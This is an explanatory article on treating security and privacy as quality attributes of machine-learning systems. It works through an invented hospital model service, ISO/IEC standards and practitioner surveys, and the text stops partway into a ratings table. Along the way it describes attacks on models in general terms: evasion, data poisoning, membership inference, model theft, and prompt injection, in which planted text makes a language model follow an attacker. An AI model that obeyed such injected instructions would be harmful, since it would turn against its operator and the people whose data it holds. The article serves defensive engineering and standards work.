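# Security and Privacy as Quality Attributes of Machine-Learning Systems

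## What does it mean to treat security and privacy as qualities of a machine-learning system?

Software engineers judge a system by properties such as security, privacy, reliability, speed and ease of maintenance. Security means protecting the system from people who try to misuse or break it, and privacy means protecting the people whose information it handles. Both ideas are older than machine learning (ML), in which a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Learning from examples gives attackers new targets. They can tamper with the examples, the file that training produces and the finished program's answers, or extract information from them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these threats as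 additional to those that all software faces.

In an invented example, a hospital group has built two models from its own patients' records and sells access to them. One examines chest scans and flags those that a doctor should read urgently. The other takes 20 fields from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and returns a risk score. The customers are mostly smaller hospitals and clinics, which pay per request. Their software sends a scan or a set of fields over the internet through a programming interface (an API) and gets an answer back. The models stay on the group's servers.

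### How an ML component is made

To build the scan model, the group's engineers gather past scans and label each one according to whether a radiologist judged it urgent. They choose a kind of model, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs the scans through the calculation, compares the results with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers then test the model on labelled scans kept out of training and, if it does well enough, put it into service. The weights then stay fixed until somebody retrains the model. Computing an answer for a new scan is called inference.

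The number of weights varies enormously between models. *Quality Attributes of ML Components*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), describes a beginner's network that sorts tiny grey pictures into ten classes. It has 266,610 weights and fits in about a megabyte. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion weights and needs about 700 gigabytes of memory. The hospital's risk score is a weighted sum of the 20 fields, converted into a probability, so it needs only 21 numbers, one weight per field and a constant.

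None of these numbers defines what makes a scan urgent. An engineer can, at least in principle, check whether ordinary code is correct by comparing it with a written specification. The scan model has no such specification, only examples and a count of how often the model gets them right.

A trained model is also useless on its own. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term ML component for the trained model together with the data pipeline that turns raw data into the model's inputs. An ML-enabled system is the whole software system that relies on one or more of these components. In the hospital case, the system includes the login, the billing, the logs and the screen on which a radiologist sees the flagged scans. Lewis and colleagues emphasize the distinction because the model is often built by separate teams or outside contractors,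 who can test only the parts they have. A model developer can check alone whether a slightly altered scan still gets the right flag, but needs access to the rest of the system to check whether a former employee's password still works.

In *Security and Privacy*, another chapter of the same textbook, Kästner (2025) advises engineers to assume that the model is vulnerable and to design the system around it, because many security properties cannot be achieved in the model alone.

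### From a quality to a requirement

Software engineers call properties such as security and privacy quality attributes. InformIT's *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture*, an excerpt from a standard textbook, defines a quality attribute as a "measurable or testable property" that shows how well a system meets its stakeholders' needs. A quality requirement, or non-functional requirement, states the degree to which a system must have such a property. A quality model is an organised list of quality attributes with definitions; the best known is the international standard ISO/IEC 25010.

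A quality model lists properties engineers should consider, but not how much of each a system needs. For example, the model that Lewis and colleagues propose for ML components includes resistance, defined as the capability "to safeguard against malicious purposes". This definition is too general to test against, and it is not meant for that. A contract or specification needs to be more specific than "the system shall be secure". According to Modern Analyst's *Security Requirements Engineering*, without effectively defined security requirements, nobody can evaluate a system for success or failure before it is built.

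A usable quality requirement has a measure and a threshold. Kästner gives the example of a system that must analyse video at 25 frames per second. Inference may take at most 40 milliseconds per frame, so engineers can discard any slower design. Bass, Clements and Kazman teach a fuller form in the textbook that InformIT excerpts. They write each quality requirement as a small scenario in which something happens to the system under stated conditions, the system responds, and a response measure makes the result testable.

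Security needs one more ingredient, because the thing that happens to the system is a person with a purpose. Traffic on a busy day does not look for the weakest point, and an attacker does. So a testable security requirement also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the hospital's interface, a requirement about keeping the service running might read like this (the numbers are as invented as the hospital):

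*When one customer with a valid account, who has read only the public documentation, sends requests as fast as possible for an hour in order to slow the service down, the service shall still answer 99 of every 100 scans from other customers within ten seconds.*

A tester can write a script that behaves like this customer, run it for an hour and count the late answers. The result applies only to that attacker. An attacker who floods the service from a thousand hijacked machines is a different threat, and the group would have to decide whether to write a separate requirement for it or accept the risk. Two engineers who disagree about whether the interface is "secure" may have different attackers in mind, and writing down the threat model is the quickest way to find out.

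Threat models for ML components have a fairly settled vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they occur (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities include control of some training data, the model, its source code or the inputs at the time of use. The weakest capability is query access, which lets the attacker send inputs and read the answers, as every paying customer of the hospital group can. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the interface returns, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but testers study them because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand those who know less.

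Even a well-written requirement does not provide the certainty that people sometimes expect of security. Much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs that hold under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used ML algorithms have no comparable security proofs, so most defences are used because they appear to work. A model that passes a test has withstood the attacks that the testers thought to try, but others may still succeed.

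Defences also have drawbacks. Kästner's examples are asking users for a phone number or a passport picture, requiring a second login step, and ending sessions early, all of which add expense and annoy people. Defending a model can also reduce its accuracy, increase computing time or make its answers less useful. These trade-offs are the best reason for treating security as one quality attribute among others, because the team then has to say how much security it wants and what it will give up for it. If the requirement is only that the system be "secure", everybody can agree to it without discussing either question.

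### Confidentiality, integrity, availability, and what privacy adds

Security engineers usually sort requirements into confidentiality (only authorised people can read sensitive information), integrity (only authorised people can create or change it) and availability (the service is there when users need it). *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) applies these categories to the whole life of an ML-enabled system, from defining the problem to maintaining the finished product, because someone may attack the system at any stage.

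In the hospital case, the ordinary requirements are that outsiders must not read the patient database, customers must not alter one another's results, and the service must stay up. Learning adds indirect routes to the same harms. An outsider who never touches the database might still infer something about a patient from the model's answers. If the group retrains the scan model on corrections that customers send in, a customer can change the model by sending false corrections, even without permission to edit it. And if someone ruins the model's accuracy, it is effectively unavailable to radiologists, even though the server still answers promptly.

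Privacy overlaps with confidentiality but extends beyond it. In *Building the Bridge Between Privacy and Cybersecurity for Federal Systems*, a NIST bulletin, Lefkovitz, Nadeau and colleagues (2017) explain that security deals with unauthorised activity, while privacy problems can also come from authorised processing. Their example is the smart electricity meter. Some communities objected to the meters mainly because the readings can reveal what people do at home even when the meters work as designed, and less because they feared that thieves would steal the data from the utility.

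The hospital's risk score can do the same. An occupational-health firm with a valid account could enter the 20 fields from a job applicant's medical form and receive a correctly computed score. The firm would then know something about the applicant's health that the applicant may not know, even though nobody had broken in and a security test of the interface would find nothing wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the applicant agreed to and what the firm may do with the score. The group can settle those questions through its contracts and choice of customers, but could hardly do so by changing the model's weights.

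Only part of privacy can become a requirement on the ML component. Lewis and colleagues define privacy for a component as the capability to produce outputs that nobody can map to personally identifying information in the inputs. This definition is narrow enough to test, but it leaves out consent, purpose and deletion. Lefkovitz and colleagues want a system to allow detailed administration of personal information, including its deletion, which they call manageability. This is difficult with a trained model, because deleting a patient's row from the database does not change the weights that the row helped to shape.

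Vassilev and colleagues observe that researchers who study attacks on ML tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality". Their own taxonomy therefore lists the copying of a model under privacy. Yet copying a risk-scoring model may harm only its owner. Lefkovitz and colleagues use trade secrets as their example of a security matter unrelated to privacy, and a model's weights are, among other things, a trade secret. It is clearer to treat the copying of a model as a loss of confidentiality and to keep "privacy" for harm to people.

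### Who would attack the hospital's models, and why

An adversarial attack is any deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or files that makes it behave wrongly. The main forms are evasion (altering an input at the time of use), poisoning (altering the training data or the model's files) and prompt injection (placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator). The hospital's models do not take instructions in text, so prompt injection does not apply to them, but evasion and poisoning do. A clinic that earns more for urgent cases could alter its scans so that the model flags them. A contractor who labels training scans could mislabel some on purpose, perhaps on behalf of a competitor or to prepare an extortion attempt.

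Training-data leakage is the recovery of information about training data from a trained model. Engineers often use the similar term "data leakage" for an unrelated mistake, train-test contamination, in which test data gets into training and inflates the scores. One form of training-data leakage is membership inference, which means determining whether a particular person's record was used to train the model. An insurer, an employer or the other side in a custody dispute might want to know this. If a medical group trained the model only on its own patients' records, learning that a person's record was included would show that the person had been treated there.

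Model theft means obtaining a model without permission, either by copying its files or by using its answers to queries to rebuild it or a close imitation. A rival company has an obvious motive, since it could sell the same risk score without first gathering data from thousands of patients. A thief may also want a private copy for practising other attacks. Kästner notes that a stolen model can make evasion and poisoning more efficient.

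Privacy-preserving training is a family of defences that limit what a trained model can reveal about the individuals in its data. The best known uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what training produces. NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset.

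A team cannot defend against all these people equally. Kästner describes the usual practice in threat modelling, which is to estimate roughly how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do, then rank the threats by the product. Kästner knew of no case in which a malicious actor had carried out membership inference outside research, but suspected that competitors often copy models from their answers without anybody noticing. On those estimates, the rival company is a more pressing worry than the insurer. Damage is harder to compare, because a stolen risk score harms the group while a leaked record harms the patient. If the group counts only its own losses, it will rank theft well ahead of leakage, and patients take no part in drawing up the ranking.

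## Where do software quality models place security and privacy?

A team that ranks threats by its own losses can overlook some threats entirely. A quality model partly remedies this by giving engineers a list of attributes to check their requirements against, but it helps only with attributes on the list. The heading an attribute appears under also matters, because it suggests who should test for it and how. Published quality models differ in where they place attacks on a trained model, and several have no entry for privacy.

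### Security in ISO/IEC 25010

The best-known list of software quality characteristics is ISO/IEC 25010, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body for electrical standards, the IEC. The current edition (ISO, 2023) divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Each has several sub-characteristics, but privacy is not listed at either level.

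ISO defines security as a product's capability to give people and other products only the data access that suits their authorisation, and "to defend against attack patterns by malicious actors". The words about malicious actors are new. The 2011 definition stopped at data access, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, still carries the older wording. Security has six sub-characteristics:

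- **Confidentiality:** the usual meaning.
- **Integrity:** the usual meaning, extended to the product's own state and to damage from computer error.
- **Non-repudiation:** the product can prove that an action took place, so that nobody can deny it later.
- **Accountability:** the product makes it possible to trace an action to the one person or program responsible.
- **Authenticity:** the product can prove that a person or resource is who or what it claims to be.
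- **Resistance:** the "capability of a product to sustain operations while under attack from a malicious actor".

ISO added resistance in 2023. Its examples of attacks are denial of service, in which someone overwhelms a system with requests, and ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays. The hospital group's requirement about a customer who floods the interface for an hour is therefore a resistance requirement. Under the 2011 edition, an engineer would probably have classed it as availability, which ISO counts as part of reliability. So ISO has long placed the three classic aims of security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) under two headings.

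The six definitions cover some attacks on a trained model better than others. Membership inference is a fairly clear breach of confidentiality. Evasion is harder to classify. A clinic that alters its own scan before sending it breaks no access rule and modifies nothing that belongs to the hospital group, and the service keeps running. Only the general phrase about attack patterns clearly covers this. ISO's advice for improving resistance, which is to use vulnerability scanners, secure coding and regular updates, also helps little. A scanner looks for known flaws in code, but the weakness the clinic exploits is in the weights.

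ISO is also revising the companion standard that defines measures for these attributes. In the draft of ISO/IEC 25023, ISO (2026) measures resistance mainly as the share of penetration attempts that fail during security testing. If testers make 200 attempts and 196 fail, the score is 0.98. This is a poor basis for a requirement because four attempts succeeded and an attacker needs only one. Testers could also raise the score by adding attempts that are sure to fail. The measure has no threat model, so two products with the same score may have been tested against very different attackers.

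### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 25059 extends the general model to AI systems. Its first edition (ISO, 2023) added several sub-characteristics, and three of the changes relate to security.

In 25010, functional correctness is the capability to provide accurate results when the intended users use the product. The AI standard adds a note that AI systems, especially those that use ML, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A scan model that gets one scan in 20 wrong may therefore be meeting its requirement, whereas a billing program that gets one invoice in 20 wrong has a bug. The note is realistic, but it makes attacks harder to recognise, because a single wrong answer is no longer evidence that something is wrong with the system. A tester has to compare the error rate with and without the attacker.

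Robustness, one of the additions, includes that comparison in its definition. It is the degree to which an AI system can keep its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". A model that is right on 95 of 100 ordinary scans but only 60 of 100 altered ones is not robust, whereas one that is right on 70 of 100 of each is. ISO places robustness under reliability, which concerns performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time, even though "any circumstances", taken literally, includes an attack. A note in 25010 attributes the limits of reliability to faults in requirements, design and implementation, or to changes of context, and does not mention attackers.

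Intervenability, which ISO added under security, is the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. In the hospital case, this would be the ability to switch off the scan model when its flags stop making sense. The definition doesn't require an attacker, and intervenability is just as useful against an ordinary malfunction. Yet ISO places the attribute that an evasion attack damages most directly under reliability, not security.

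Lewis and colleagues point out that the first edition also lacks resistance as a security sub-characteristic, because it builds on the older version of 25010. The accompanying guidance, ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO, 2024), therefore lists the five older security sub-characteristics and intervenability, but nothing about continuing to work under attack.

A second edition should close this gap. The vote on the draft ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the version that the European Committee for Standardization circulated, lists four main changes:

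- alignment with the 2023 edition of 25010, which brings in resistance and the safety characteristic;
- alignment with ISO/IEC 25019, which covers quality in use, meaning the effects of using a product;
- a new quality model for AI services;
- environmental sustainability as a new sub-characteristic of performance efficiency.

The draft's introduction lists security, confidentiality, compliance, authenticity, resistance and recoverability as examples of cybersecurity. The selection is odd because recoverability belongs to reliability in the draft's own table, compliance is not in that table, and the examples omit integrity and robustness. This may just be loose drafting, but it suggests that the committee does not regard the boundary between reliability and security as strict. The text may still change. arc42 already refers to a final draft, and CEN's record gives July 2027 as the publication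 date.

### Where privacy went

The draft mentions privacy in the quality-in-use part, in a note to the attribute "societal and ethical risk mitigation". The note lists privacy among about a dozen concerns, between the promotion of human value and human control of technology. The note does not define it, so a team checking its requirements against the list would have no privacy criterion to test.

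The draft of 25023 has one relevant measure, under confidentiality. It is 1 minus the share of personal data items that a product collects without needing them. ISO's example is a registration form that asks for a person's blood type and never uses it. If the hospital group's form had an unused blood type field in addition to the 20 fields that the risk score uses, the result would be 1 − 1/21, or about 0.95. ISO classes this measure as optional, while the other six confidentiality measures are in the recommended baseline. The measure also covers only the data a product collects, so the hospital group could drop the blood type field, score a perfect 1, and still run a model whose answers could let an outsider infer who was in the training data.

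One explanation is that ISO deals with privacy elsewhere. In slides from February 2024, van der Veer, of the consultancy Software Improvement Group, showed AI security and AI privacy as separate ISO projects, numbered 27090 and 27091. Handling privacy separately is defensible because much of it depends on consent and purpose, but an engineer who works only from the quality model will not see privacy treated as a property of the product.

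### Does robustness belong to reliability or to security?

There is a good argument for ISO's choice. A scan can differ from the training scans because of dust on a detector, a new machine or a dishonest clinic, and since the model becomes less accurate in each case, it is simpler to use one attribute for all of them. This causes a problem in testing, because reliability engineers usually simulate accidents, for example with random noise, rather than deliberate manipulation.

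Tests with random noise can miss the worst an attacker could do to the hospital's risk score, which is based on a weighted sum of 20 fields. Suppose the weights are equal in size, some positive and some negative, and each field can shift up or down by one small unit. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so the sum typically moves by about 4.5 times (the square root of 20) the effect of a single shift. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose shifts that all move the sum in the same direction, for a total of 20 times that effect. A random trial has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2^20) of producing that combination, so a tester who ran 10,000 trials would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing it.

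The gap widens with the number of inputs. If a model of the same simple kind had 10,000 pixels as inputs, random shifts would typically move the sum by 100 times the effect of one shift, while an attacker could move it by 10,000 times that effect. Real image models are more complicated, but the gap has the same cause. An attacker chooses shifts that all push in the same direction, which random shifts rarely do.

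TS 25058 places robustness under reliability, but its clause on robustness also covers attacks. ISO begins the clause with normal operating conditions, where it suggests using test scenarios, simulation and random noise to make the system more robust. It then covers rare and abnormal events, and finally attacks, for which it recommends generating adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the model err) and training the model on them. An engineer who reads the whole clause will therefore test with an attacker in mind. But ISO deliberately gives no measurements or thresholds in this document, and a team in a hurry could stop after the part on normal conditions and report that it had tested robustness. ISO indicates that the planned second edition will add a set of quality measures.

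ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), a standard on mathematical methods for checking the robustness of neural networks, treats robustness as a matter of reliability. Yet these methods are typically used to prove that no small change to an input can alter the label, which also guarantees that an attacker cannot alter it with such a change. In Europe, CEN's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, classifies adversarial examples and data poisoning as security issues.

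Lewis and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, split the attribute into robustness and resistance. They define robustness as the capability to preserve functional correctness under specified fault modes or conditions, and place it under "Continued Operation". They place resistance, which covers malicious purposes, under "Security and Privacy". This seems the better arrangement for writing requirements. The hospital group would write one requirement about dusty detectors and another about dishonest clinics, so nobody could present a test of the first as a test of the second.

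### What a model developer can test

Lewis and colleagues also criticize 25059 for mixing attributes of the ML component with attributes of the whole system. Their example is co-existence, the capability to share an environment with other products without harming them. Nobody can assess co-existence from the model alone. A developer who receives the full ISO list therefore gets some items they cannot test, with no indication of which ones.

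Security has more attributes that depend on the system around the model than most quality areas do. Non-repudiation and accountability require logs, which a model's weights do not provide. Intervenability requires a switch and a person with the authority to use it. Authenticity concerns the identity of whoever calls the interface, which the scan model does not receive.

A system attribute can still constrain the component. Co-existence, for example, may limit how much memory the model uses. Only a test of the whole service can show that the hospital group has met its flooding requirement, but the ten-second limit also caps how long the scan model may spend on each scan. Lewis and colleagues call this a system-derived requirement, and a developer who is told the limit can test against it without having the rest of the system.

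The team took 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two studies and merged the duplicates into 80 groups. Four members, two from software engineering and two from data science, then marked each group as testable on the component, applying to the system but placing demands on the component, or testable only on the whole system. A group could have both of the first two marks. The team judged 44 groups testable on the component and ten testable only on the system. These judgements were not obvious. Before the four discussed their differences, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.539, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

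After further merging, the model has 30 attributes in seven categories. "Security and Privacy" is tied with "Consistency" as the smallest category and contains only privacy and resistance. Of ISO's six security sub-characteristics, only resistance keeps its name, but its meaning is much wider. ISO uses it to mean staying in operation, while the model uses it to mean safeguarding against malicious purposes of any kind, so a contract that uses the word should state which meaning applies.

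The two entries leave it unclear where some threats belong. The definition of privacy is limited to personally identifying information "in inputs". That plainly covers what a customer types in, but whether it covers the training records that membership inference targets is open to interpretation. Model theft fits only under resistance, which must then cover evasion and poisoning as well. These threats need different tests, which may be part of the reason why practitioners whom Lewis and colleagues surveyed rated resistance the hardest attribute to test.

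### Two other arrangements

Classifications based on other sources use different headings. In *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, De Martino and Palomba (2023) reviewed 69 papers and sorted the 30 requirements they found into six classes, with security and privacy both under resiliency. This suits security well enough but privacy less well, because a smart meter or a risk score can harm people's privacy while working exactly as designed, with no disturbance to recover from.

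*Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (Chouliaras, Kiełczewski and colleagues, 2023), from the travel company Booking.com, presents a new quality model based partly on Wikipedia's list of system quality attributes. The model has 29 attributes under seven headings. Vulnerability, meaning how easily someone can use or abuse the system for malicious purposes, is under "Responsibility" with fairness and explainability. A separate heading, "Robustness", covers availability, resilience, adaptability and scalability. The model has no privacy attribute.

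The omission matters because the company's engineers use the model to decide which working practices to adopt first. Thirteen of them scored 41 practices, such as versioning data or monitoring a model in service, for their influence on each attribute. The value of a set of practices *X* is then

*f(X)* = Σ *w*(*c*) · min(*k*, Σ *u*(*p*, *c*)),

where the outer sum runs over the attributes *c* and the inner one over the practices *p* in the set. Here *u* is the influence of a practice on an attribute, and *w* is the attribute's importance, from 0 to 1. The cap *k* stops a team from earning endless credit on one attribute. Chouliaras and colleagues set it at 24, which one practice that fully addresses an attribute earns alone. Because privacy is not among the attributes, a practice that protects only privacy adds nothing to *f*, and the method will never recommend it. A team could cover all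 29 attributes and have done nothing about training-data leakage. Vulnerability at least enters the sum, and Chouliaras and colleagues remark that systems open to the outside should be invulnerable even at the cost of accuracy, which a team can express by giving that attribute a high weight.

| Model | Robustness | Withstanding attackers | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) | no such attribute | security, as resistance | none |
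| ISO/IEC 25059, first edition | reliability | no separate attribute | no separate attribute |
| ISO/IEC 25059, draft second edition | reliability | security, as resistance | a note on societal and ethical risk |
| Lewis and colleagues | continued operation | security and privacy, as resistance | security and privacy |
| Chouliaras and colleagues | a heading of its own | responsibility, as vulnerability | none |

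### A catalogue of threats: ISO/IEC 27090

On 14 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats specific to AI systems. It applies to any organisation that develops or uses such systems. Work on it began in 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, says its *AI Exchange* shaped the text.

According to IsecT's guide *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion (recovering training data from a model), model theft, prompt injection and output injection. Each gets about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. A separate clause covers how mitigations interact with the threats and with one another. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets at risk, another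 describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and a third covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

The life-cycle mapping shows when each attack becomes possible, whereas 25010 lists resistance without any indication of timing. With a map of attacks by stage, the hospital group's engineers could start with poisoning, which is a threat from the day a contractor labels the first scans, and go on to evasion and model theft, which become possible when the interface opens to customers. Each entry identifies the attacker for a requirement, but the team still has to choose the measure and the threshold.

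According to ISO's summary of the standard, established cybersecurity practices remain essential. For most organisations, two older standards cover these practices: ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27002, which lists controls such as access restrictions and logging. The new standard adds to them but cannot replace them. A hospital group that followed only ISO/IEC 27090 might defend its scan model well but fail to disable a former employee's password.

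IsecT criticizes the standard for dealing mainly with deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely leaving out design flaws, bugs, power failures and insider threats. Leaving out accidents is reasonable in a security standard, since reliability already covers them. The omission of insiders matters more for ML, because many people handle the training data before a model exists. The contractor who mislabels scans on purpose is carrying out one of the attacks in the catalogue, but the usual controls on outsiders would not stop them because they have legitimate access.

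## Do practitioners put security and privacy first?

Standards such as ISO/IEC 27090 list threats, but a team still has to decide how much time to spend on them. Some experts put security and privacy near the top of a team's priorities. In most studies, practitioners (people who build, test or run ML-enabled systems) give them lower priority, especially privacy. The studies are all small, and no more than 48 people answered a question about priorities in any of them. The researchers also asked different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

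### Where the claim finds support

Pons and Ozkaya (2019) argue in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* that five attributes, including security and privacy, will decide whether AI succeeds in the public sector. The other three are data centricity (designing the system around how its data is structured and behaves), sustainability (keeping the system working while its data, model and software change at different speeds) and explainability (being able to show how the system reached a result).

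Pons and Ozkaya base their argument on regulation. A company selling ordinary software may value good security because it makes the product easier to sell, but in the public sector a regulator needs assurances about attributes such as security before it can judge whether a system complies with the law. Their examples come from healthcare. They argue that an AI system accepts too wide a range of inputs for testers to establish its security by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of random or malformed input. They also note that people are often identifiable in large collections of supposedly anonymous data, and that this risk alone has deterred developers from building some healthcare applications.

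Pons and Ozkaya argue this from expertise and did not survey anyone. They also did not weigh the five attributes against accuracy or reliability, which are not on their list. They picked attributes that AI makes harder to achieve, and those are not necessarily the most important ones. If the hospital group's scan model flagged the wrong scans, nobody would buy it, however well the group protected it.

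Researchers mention the two attributes often as well. Indykov (2025), in *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps*, a thesis on how companies develop and operate ML systems, includes a review of 206 papers. He used 37 of them to count how many named each quality attribute. The table shows seven of the 42 attributes he found:

| Attribute | Papers naming it (of 37) |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 19 |
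| Safety | 19 |
| Security | 18 |
| Explainability | 18 |
| Privacy | 17 |
| Reliability | 16 |
| Accuracy | 10 |

Security ties for third place and privacy comes fifth, but the count measures how often authors mention an attribute, not how much it matters to them. Accuracy ranks well below both, perhaps partly because authors use several words for it. Indykov counted "correctness" (nine papers) and "functional suitability" (eight) separately, whereas security usually goes by one name. Authors may also see little need to list something as obvious as accuracy. Even on this count, about half the papers do not name security.

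The best evidence that practitioners prioritize security comes from one of the two studies that Lewis and colleagues drew on for their quality model. The researchers interviewed ten people with experience of ML in industry, then ran an online survey from September 2021 to April 2022, in which up to 30 people answered each question. Respondents rated 25 attributes on a scale from "not important" to "very important", and accuracy, reliability, integrity and security came out highest. Privacy was rated much lower, and four respondents called it "not important", more than for any other attribute.

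The result for security is weaker than it looks, because the study counted software developers in universities as practitioners. Of the 30 respondents, 14 were researchers, and only ten described themselves as working purely in industry. In the industry group, reliability, accuracy and integrity stood out, but security did not. The ten interviewees also gave integrity and security less weight than the survey respondents did. The people who rated privacy highly were those who worked in both industry and academia.

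The answers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, which they were not, four dismissals out of 30 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 31% for the share of practitioners who dismiss privacy.

A rating scale also makes it easy to favour security, because respondents could call all 25 attributes very important without having to give up one for another. Designing a system requires such trade-offs, so design decisions are a stricter test of how much practitioners value security.

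### What shapes a design

Serban and Visser (2021), in *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, surveyed 48 people who had helped make decisions about software architecture, meaning how a system is divided into parts and how the parts communicate. They asked each person to name the most important decision drivers in a recent ML project, the considerations that did most to shape its design. Scalability (the ability to cope with growing demand) and hardware limits were among the top drivers, while privacy and security "rank very low". Ten earlier interviews had given similar results, with scalability, hardware and data at the top, followed by interpretability.

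Serban and Visser find the survey result concerning because policy documents describe security and privacy as paramount for trustworthy ML. They suspect that research on ML security has given architects little they can use. They write that researchers had by then broken every defence against adversarial examples, so an architect worried about evasion would have had no dependable defence to build in. Their explanation is conjecture, but it fits the later finding by Lewis and colleagues that practitioners consider resistance the hardest attribute to test.

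Another possible explanation is the wording of the question. A driver is something that makes an architect prefer one design to another. If the hospital group would encrypt its patient database under every design it was considering, encryption would not help an architect choose between them, and the architect might leave security off the list of drivers while still caring about it. I expect this explains part of the low ranking for conventional security. It explains less for attacks on the model, because few teams can take a defence against evasion for granted.

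The way the solutions were classified hints at this. Serban and Visser asked the respondents to link the solutions in the study to the attributes in ISO/IEC 25010. The only security attribute the respondents linked to any solution was accountability, through records showing which model and data led to each decision. The solutions for managing a model's users include authentication and access control, which most engineers would call security measures, but the respondents linked them to analysability and deployability.

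The sample also differs from the setting that Pons and Ozkaya had in mind. Most of the 48 worked for technology companies or other businesses that use ML, and only 9% worked for governmental organisations. None of the ten interviewees reported regulatory restrictions on their ML projects, although one worked for a medical company and another in transport. Serban and Visser attribute this to ML regulation still being in draft or not yet enforceable. Their results are therefore weak evidence about public-sector systems under a demanding regulator, and they do not refute Pons and Ozkaya.

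Suppliers give a similar answer. Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber (2025), in *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, interviewed six people at four Swedish companies that build, integrate or maintain AI for other businesses. All four companies named functional suitability (doing what the client needs), reliability and resource efficiency as priorities, and none named security or privacy. Some also named maintainability, usability, fairness, data quality, accuracy or explainability.

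Yet three of the four companies take steps to protect security or privacy. One encrypts data where security or privacy is critical, for example in healthcare, and two have data governance, meaning rules and procedures for handling data. The company that uses encryption said that security rarely conflicts with resource efficiency, but that when it does, it seriously affects the whole project plan because the company may have to bring in encryption specialists. Another company typically puts security ahead of maintainability when a customer requires it.

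These companies seem to have understood a priority as something they bring to every project, and to treat security as something a particular client orders. Indykov and colleagues were surprised that nobody raised security or privacy concerns about sending training data to outside cloud services, which all four companies use. They suggest that the suppliers trust their tools and leave the decision about the cloud to the client. Leaving it to the client is reasonable if the client knows it has a decision to make. A small clinic that buys a model may assume that the supplier has dealt with these concerns, and then neither writes a requirement.

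Four companies are too few to establish much. If one supplier in three treated security as a priority, four suppliers picked at random would still include none about 20% of the time ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20). These four were also not picked at random. Indykov and colleagues looked for companies with established ways of handling attributes "like reliability, resource efficiency, maintainability, accuracy, and explainability", a list that includes neither security nor privacy, so they could easily have missed companies known mainly for their security work.

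### What people think of testing

What a team tests can also show its priorities. In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 people from a government technology transition centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation. Before showing them the new quality model, the researchers asked an open question about which properties the respondents usually test, or should test, for ML models.

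Practitioners gave 128 answers, of which about 19% concerned accuracy and related measures of prediction quality. Inference quality, latency (the delay before the model returns a result) and bias followed with about 6% each, and privacy came up once.

The question covered what people should test as well as what they do test, so respondents could have mentioned privacy without ever having run a privacy test, yet only one mentioned it. However, answers to an open question depend on memory as well as priorities, and more than half the respondents either did not know the idea of a quality attribute or had only read about it.

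When the same people rated the importance of testing each of the 30 attributes in the model, their top five were reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness. Privacy and resistance were in neither the top five nor the bottom five, although hardly any respondents had thought of privacy unprompted. This difference between prompted and unprompted answers is a good reason to distrust surveys that only ask people to rate a list. Explainability, which Pons and Ozkaya had also called one of their five priorities, was in the bottom five.

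The survey gives only limited evidence that difficulty explains the lack of privacy testing. Retrainability, the ability to produce a new version of a model from new data, also came up just once in the open answers, even though respondents rated it among the five easiest attributes to test. People may test what their tools already report, and training tools report accuracy by default.

Survey respondents also noted whether each property applied to language models, traditional models or both. They considered 70% of the properties relevant to both. Output sanitization, which means checking or cleaning a model's output before something else uses it, was one of seven they considered more relevant to language models. Every answer that fell under security and privacy applied to language models, either alone or together with traditional ones. That may mean language models have made some practitioners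 think more about security, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

### One group of interviewees, two results

The clearest demonstration of how much the categories matter comes from two versions of one project. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 15 people who work on AI at 15 different companies. The interviewees rated 11 attributes from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). Wang and colleagues list 14 ratings for each attribute. Six of the 11 are shown here, with means worked out from those ratings:

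| Attribute | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Mean |
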